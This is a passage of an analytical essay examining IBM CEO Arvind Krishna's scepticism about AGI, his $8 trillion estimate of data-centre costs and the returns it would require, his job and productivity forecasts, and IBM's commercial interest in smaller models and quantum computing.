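In his most quoted remark about AGI, on The Verge's Decoder podcast in December 2025, Krishna put the chance of reaching it with current technology at no more than 1% (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *IBM CEO warns there's 'no way' hyperscalers like Google and Amazon will*; Morgan, 2025, *IBM's CEO Says GenAI Is Great For Enterprise*). He expected large language models to be very useful to businesses, but said AGI would need "more technologies than the current LLM path".

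At Davos the following month, he said in an NDTV interview, *Is India Behind US, China In AI?*, that believing in AGI "is like religion". He disagreed with people who expect more training and larger models to produce it. He thinks the scientific gap is that nobody knows how to infuse knowledge into models. A language model learns facts and rules from examples and stores them across billions of adjustable numbers, where nobody can easily look one up or correct it. A database or a set of logical rules stores its contents explicitly, so a program can check an answer against them. Krishna seems to want AI that combines language models with this kind of explicit knowledge.

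Krishna has published no calculation behind the 1%, so it is best read as an expert's strong doubt. It also covers only one technology, while the total chance of AGI includes the chance that somebody invents whatever that technology lacks. A person could therefore accept his 1% and still agree with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel that AGI will probably arrive this century.

It also isn't clear what counts as current technology. The Riemann proof already combined a language model with a form of explicit knowledge, the logical rules built into Lean. If Krishna would call that combination a new technology, AGI could arrive by a similar route without proving him wrong.

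His definition of AGI is another difficulty. In the March 2025 interview, he described it as AI that could answer questions that Einstein, Oppenheimer and all the Nobel laureates put together could not. Most writers would call that superintelligence. If he still meant this by AGI in December, we can infer little from his 1% estimate about when AI will match an ordinary expert.

In the same interview he explained his doubt by saying that AI learns from existing knowledge and doesn't try to work out what comes next. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are strong evidence against this as a general rule, because there was no existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis to learn from. He may still be right about fields where answers are hard to check.

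His argument at Davos against relying on scale was weaker. He observed that the ten largest language models all performed about equally well, and concluded that the next leap wouldn't come from size. But if ten companies build models of similar size at about the same time, we should expect similar results, even if a much larger model could do better.

The software loop requires AI that can do AI research, not AGI, and such a system might help discover the technology Krishna thinks is missing. To rule out an explosion, he would have to argue that language models can't contribute enough to that search, and the 1% figure doesn't cover that question.

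### The $8 trillion calculation

Krishna's case against the spending is much more explicit. He told The Verge's podcast that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $80 billion, and that companies chasing AGI had plans for around 100 gigawatts. Goldman Sachs figures cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez imply that AI data centres were using a little under 8 gigawatts at the time. The calculation is:

100 gigawatts × $80 billion = $8 trillion

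$8 trillion × 10% = $800 billion a year.

Krishna described the $800 billion as the profit needed "just to pay for the interest", and said there was "no way" to earn a return on such an investment. His figure implies a 10% cost of capital. That would be a high rate for a loan to a very profitable company, but it is a reasonable return for shareholders to expect from a risky project. At 5%, the yearly cost would be $400 billion.

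The $80 billion figure is also uncertain. Morgan had heard $50 billion per gigawatt and suspected that Krishna's number included electricity over the life of the chips. At $50 billion, the total would fall to $5 trillion.

More importantly, $800 billion repays none of the original money. Krishna said companies must use the equipment within five years and then "throw it away and refill it". But elsewhere in the interview, he said that only the chips wear out that fast, and that the other half, including concrete, steel, power plants and networks, stays useful. The table shows how much companies would have to earn each year, after paying for staff and electricity, to recover their money with a 10% return.

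| Assumption | Needed each year |
|---|---|
| $8 trillion, interest only (Krishna's figure) | $0.8 trillion |
| $8 trillion, all of it useless after five years | $2.1 trillion |
| $8 trillion, half lasting five years and half lasting 20 | $1.5 trillion |
| $5 trillion, half lasting five years and half lasting 20 | $0.95 trillion |

Even with the cheaper data centres and longer-lasting buildings, the requirement is higher than Krishna's headline figure. It may be higher still if the $80 billion covers only chips, as Williams describes it in *IBM's Krishna*, because the buildings would then cost extra.

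Krishna also expects computing to become about 30 times cheaper within five years. He assumes a tenfold gain each from better chip manufacturing, new chip designs and software, which together would make computing a thousand times cheaper. He then takes the square root of that, about 30, in case the industry achieves only part of it. His manufacturing figure looks optimistic, since doubling every two years gives less than a sixfold gain in five years. But most published estimates of software gains exceed tenfold well within five years, so his figure there looks cautious. A thirtyfold gain overall is therefore plausible.

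A fall of that size would help companies replace their chips but hurt those that had bought early. Replacing $4 trillion worth of chips with equally powerful ones would cost only about $130 billion, but competitors could buy at the new price too. If the price of computing fell steadily by a factor of 30 over five years, it would roughly halve each year, and a chip rented out at the market price would earn about half of its five-year income in the first year.

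In June 2026, however, Krishna said that the hourly price of renting AI chips had doubled in six months (Masters of Scale, *IBM's $10 billion bet on what comes after AI*). Better chips may eventually make computing cheaper, but while demand grows faster than supply, owners of old chips can earn more than his long-term forecast suggests.

In that interview he also applied the calculation to the 125 gigawatts that companies had promised within two to three years, which would cost between $8 trillion and $12 trillion. At $80 billion per gigawatt, the cost is $10 trillion, and 10% of that is the "close to a trillion dollars" of profit he said this would require. He estimated that earning that profit would take $4 trillion of extra revenue in the best case, and asked where the revenue would come from.

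In another 2026 podcast, reported in IBTimes UK's *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna Says AI Is Not A Bubble*, Krishna estimated that an investment of $6 trillion to $8 trillion would bring in only $1 trillion to $2 trillion a year in extra revenue and pay for itself in seven years. The bottom of that revenue range is too low, because repaying the investment over seven years takes about $0.9 trillion to $1.1 trillion a year. Revenue of $1 trillion would leave almost nothing for running costs such as electricity and staff.

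Whether revenue can reach $4 trillion depends on how long it keeps growing. If an industry's revenue started at $200 billion and tripled every year, as AI companies' revenue recently has, it would pass $4 trillion in less than three years. Few industries sustain such growth, and $4 trillion is roughly 3% to 4% of the world's output, so Krishna's doubt is reasonable. But his conclusion depends as much on his forecast of demand as on the cost of the data centres.

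### Why AI could be valuable and its builders still lose money

Krishna has said that AI will unlock trillions of dollars of productivity, which seems to conflict with his doubts about revenue. He reconciles the two by predicting that AI models will become commodities, products that customers can swap for a rival's at little cost. Competition would then push prices down, and the companies that use AI would get most of the benefit. He expects only three or four of about a dozen leading model developers to survive. In November, he told journalists that before the end of the decade, open models, which anyone can download and run, would handle 80% of the text that AI processes. That would limit what the other developers could charge.

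Krishna denies that this makes AI a bubble. He compares it with the fibre-optic cables that companies laid around 2000, many of which lost their first investors money. Other companies bought such assets for perhaps 30 cents on the dollar and profited. Nilay Patel, who interviewed him for The Verge, objected that fibre laid decades ago still works, whereas chips fail or become obsolete. Krishna replied that operators could run chips more gently to make them last longer, and that much of the rest of a data centre would survive.

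If he is right, a crash could bankrupt several AI companies and leave most of their computing power running under new owners. It would probably delay later data centres and any progress that depends on more chips. It would not show that AGI is impossible, or even that AI research had to stop, since an investment can lose money simply because its product sells for too little.

### Krishna's 2026 forecasts

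Krishna still has doubts about AGI, but he has become more confident about what AI can do for businesses. In May 2026 he compared AI in most companies to a light bulb, because it helps summarize emails and prepare meetings but doesn't change how a company runs. He expected it to become more like the electric motors that transformed factories, and predicted a 40% rise in business productivity by 2030. In August he told Millward (*IBM CEO Krishna*, 2026) that gains of 30% to 40% were realistic and that extreme cases might reach 10 to 20 times. He still considered AI too risky for tasks such as financial transactions, where a system may have to be right 99.9999% of the time.

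By November, he was saying that AI agents could write code better than most humans. In NDTV's *AI Agents Could Displace About 10% Of Workers In 5 Years*, he said AI couldn't handle roughly 60% of the world's jobs, such as cooking and driving trucks, but that agents could take on half of the remaining 40%, or 20% of all jobs, within five years. However, he also spoke of 10% of the population needing other work. The same month, he gave journalists in India a range of 10% to 20% of jobs over a decade. He hopes for progress in medicine but isn't sure it will reach the "nirvana" some people have claimed.

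Krishna expects total employment to rise anyway, because people will have to write a billion agents, maintain them and check their work. Yet in NDTV Profit's *AI Could Take 20% Of Global Work*, he predicts that very few humans will write code in five years. He reconciles the two forecasts by saying that people will decide what an agent should do and judge whether it has done it.

This is the closest he comes to discussing recursive self-improvement. If people must specify and check every new agent, they limit how fast AI can improve itself. If agents learn to do this work too, that limit disappears, and so do many of the jobs he expects. He assumes people will keep the role but doesn't explain why AI couldn't learn it.

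IBM's research includes a small example of AI helping to improve computers. In *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna*, an article for Fortune, Krishna (2026) describes a system that ran 3,000 AI agents at once. One of its tasks was to design hardware for correcting errors in quantum computers. An open model produced a design with a 52-fold speed-up for $26, while a leading commercial model achieved a 204-fold speed-up for $299. Krishna also reports that software improvements, including storing text the agents had already read, let the same hardware do seven times as much work.

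That sevenfold gain is the kind of improvement the software loop relies on. But people built the system, and one gain doesn't show that the next would be as easy to find. Krishna uses the comparison between models to argue that companies should use cheap models for early drafts and expensive ones for final designs. The comparison also shows why the best models may keep their customers, since an extra $273 is very little to pay for a design nearly four times as fast, if the design is worth manufacturing.

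### IBM's commercial interest

IBM has reasons to prefer a future in which giant language models don't lead to AGI, since it doesn't compete to build them. It sells smaller models, along with software that helps companies run and supervise models from many developers. In an opinion piece for Fortune (2025), Krishna wrote that the future of AI would be built with "smaller, open-source models". The November article includes a disclosure that IBM sells the type of software it recommends.

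Krishna's technical case for small models is partly sound. In TIME's *How IBM CEO Arvind Krishna Is Thinking About AI and Quantum Computing*, he said that a model controlling a blast furnace must be right every time, and that a small model built for the purpose may be more accurate than a general one. But he has overstated the savings. In May 2025 he said that running a model 100 times as large would probably take 10,000 times as much energy and computing. For an ordinary language model, the computing needed per word grows roughly in line with its size, so the factor is closer to 100. Training such a model would take closer to 10,000 times as much computing if the developer also used 100 times as much data. Krishna has since said that small models cost about a hundredth as much to run.

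IBM's other large bet is quantum computers, which use the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary machines. IBM plans to invest $10 billion in them over five years and expects significant revenue from them by 2028 or 2029. In March 2025, Krishna said that quantum computing, not AI, would be the key to faster scientific discovery. If language models keep making discoveries themselves, IBM will have a harder time convincing customers of that.

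None of this makes Krishna's arguments wrong. Morgan says they could be sour grapes, because Nvidia rather than IBM dominates AI hardware, but thinks Krishna may simply be "the adult in the room". Anyone can check the $8 trillion calculation without trusting him. His 1% estimate depends entirely on his judgement, so his interests matter more there, just as an AI company head's interests matter when predicting that AGI is near.

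### IBM's web page on the singularity

IBM has published one page that discusses the singularity by name, an introductory article by staff writer Mucci titled *What is the technological singularity?* Nothing in it suggests that it represents the views of Rometty or Krishna. Mucci says that the idea belongs to science fiction for now, but he thinks it is still worth considering because that might help people steer AI.

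Mucci describes several objections without choosing between them. One is that automation could cause mass unemployment and a downturn, which would cut off the investment a singularity needs. Another is that computers can't truly understand anything. Whether they can is a serious philosophical question, but a machine that designed better machines would speed up progress even if it understood nothing.

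He also cites the heat from crowded chips and the electricity used in training, which he compares to the yearly use of hundreds of homes. That comparison is out of date for the largest models. A training run of 10²⁶ operations on H100 chips at 40% of their top speed, with servers and cooling doubling the power, would use about as much electricity as 9,000 American homes do in a year. A one-gigawatt power station could supply that in about four days. Keeping 100 gigawatts of data centres running all year would be harder, because it would take 100 such stations.
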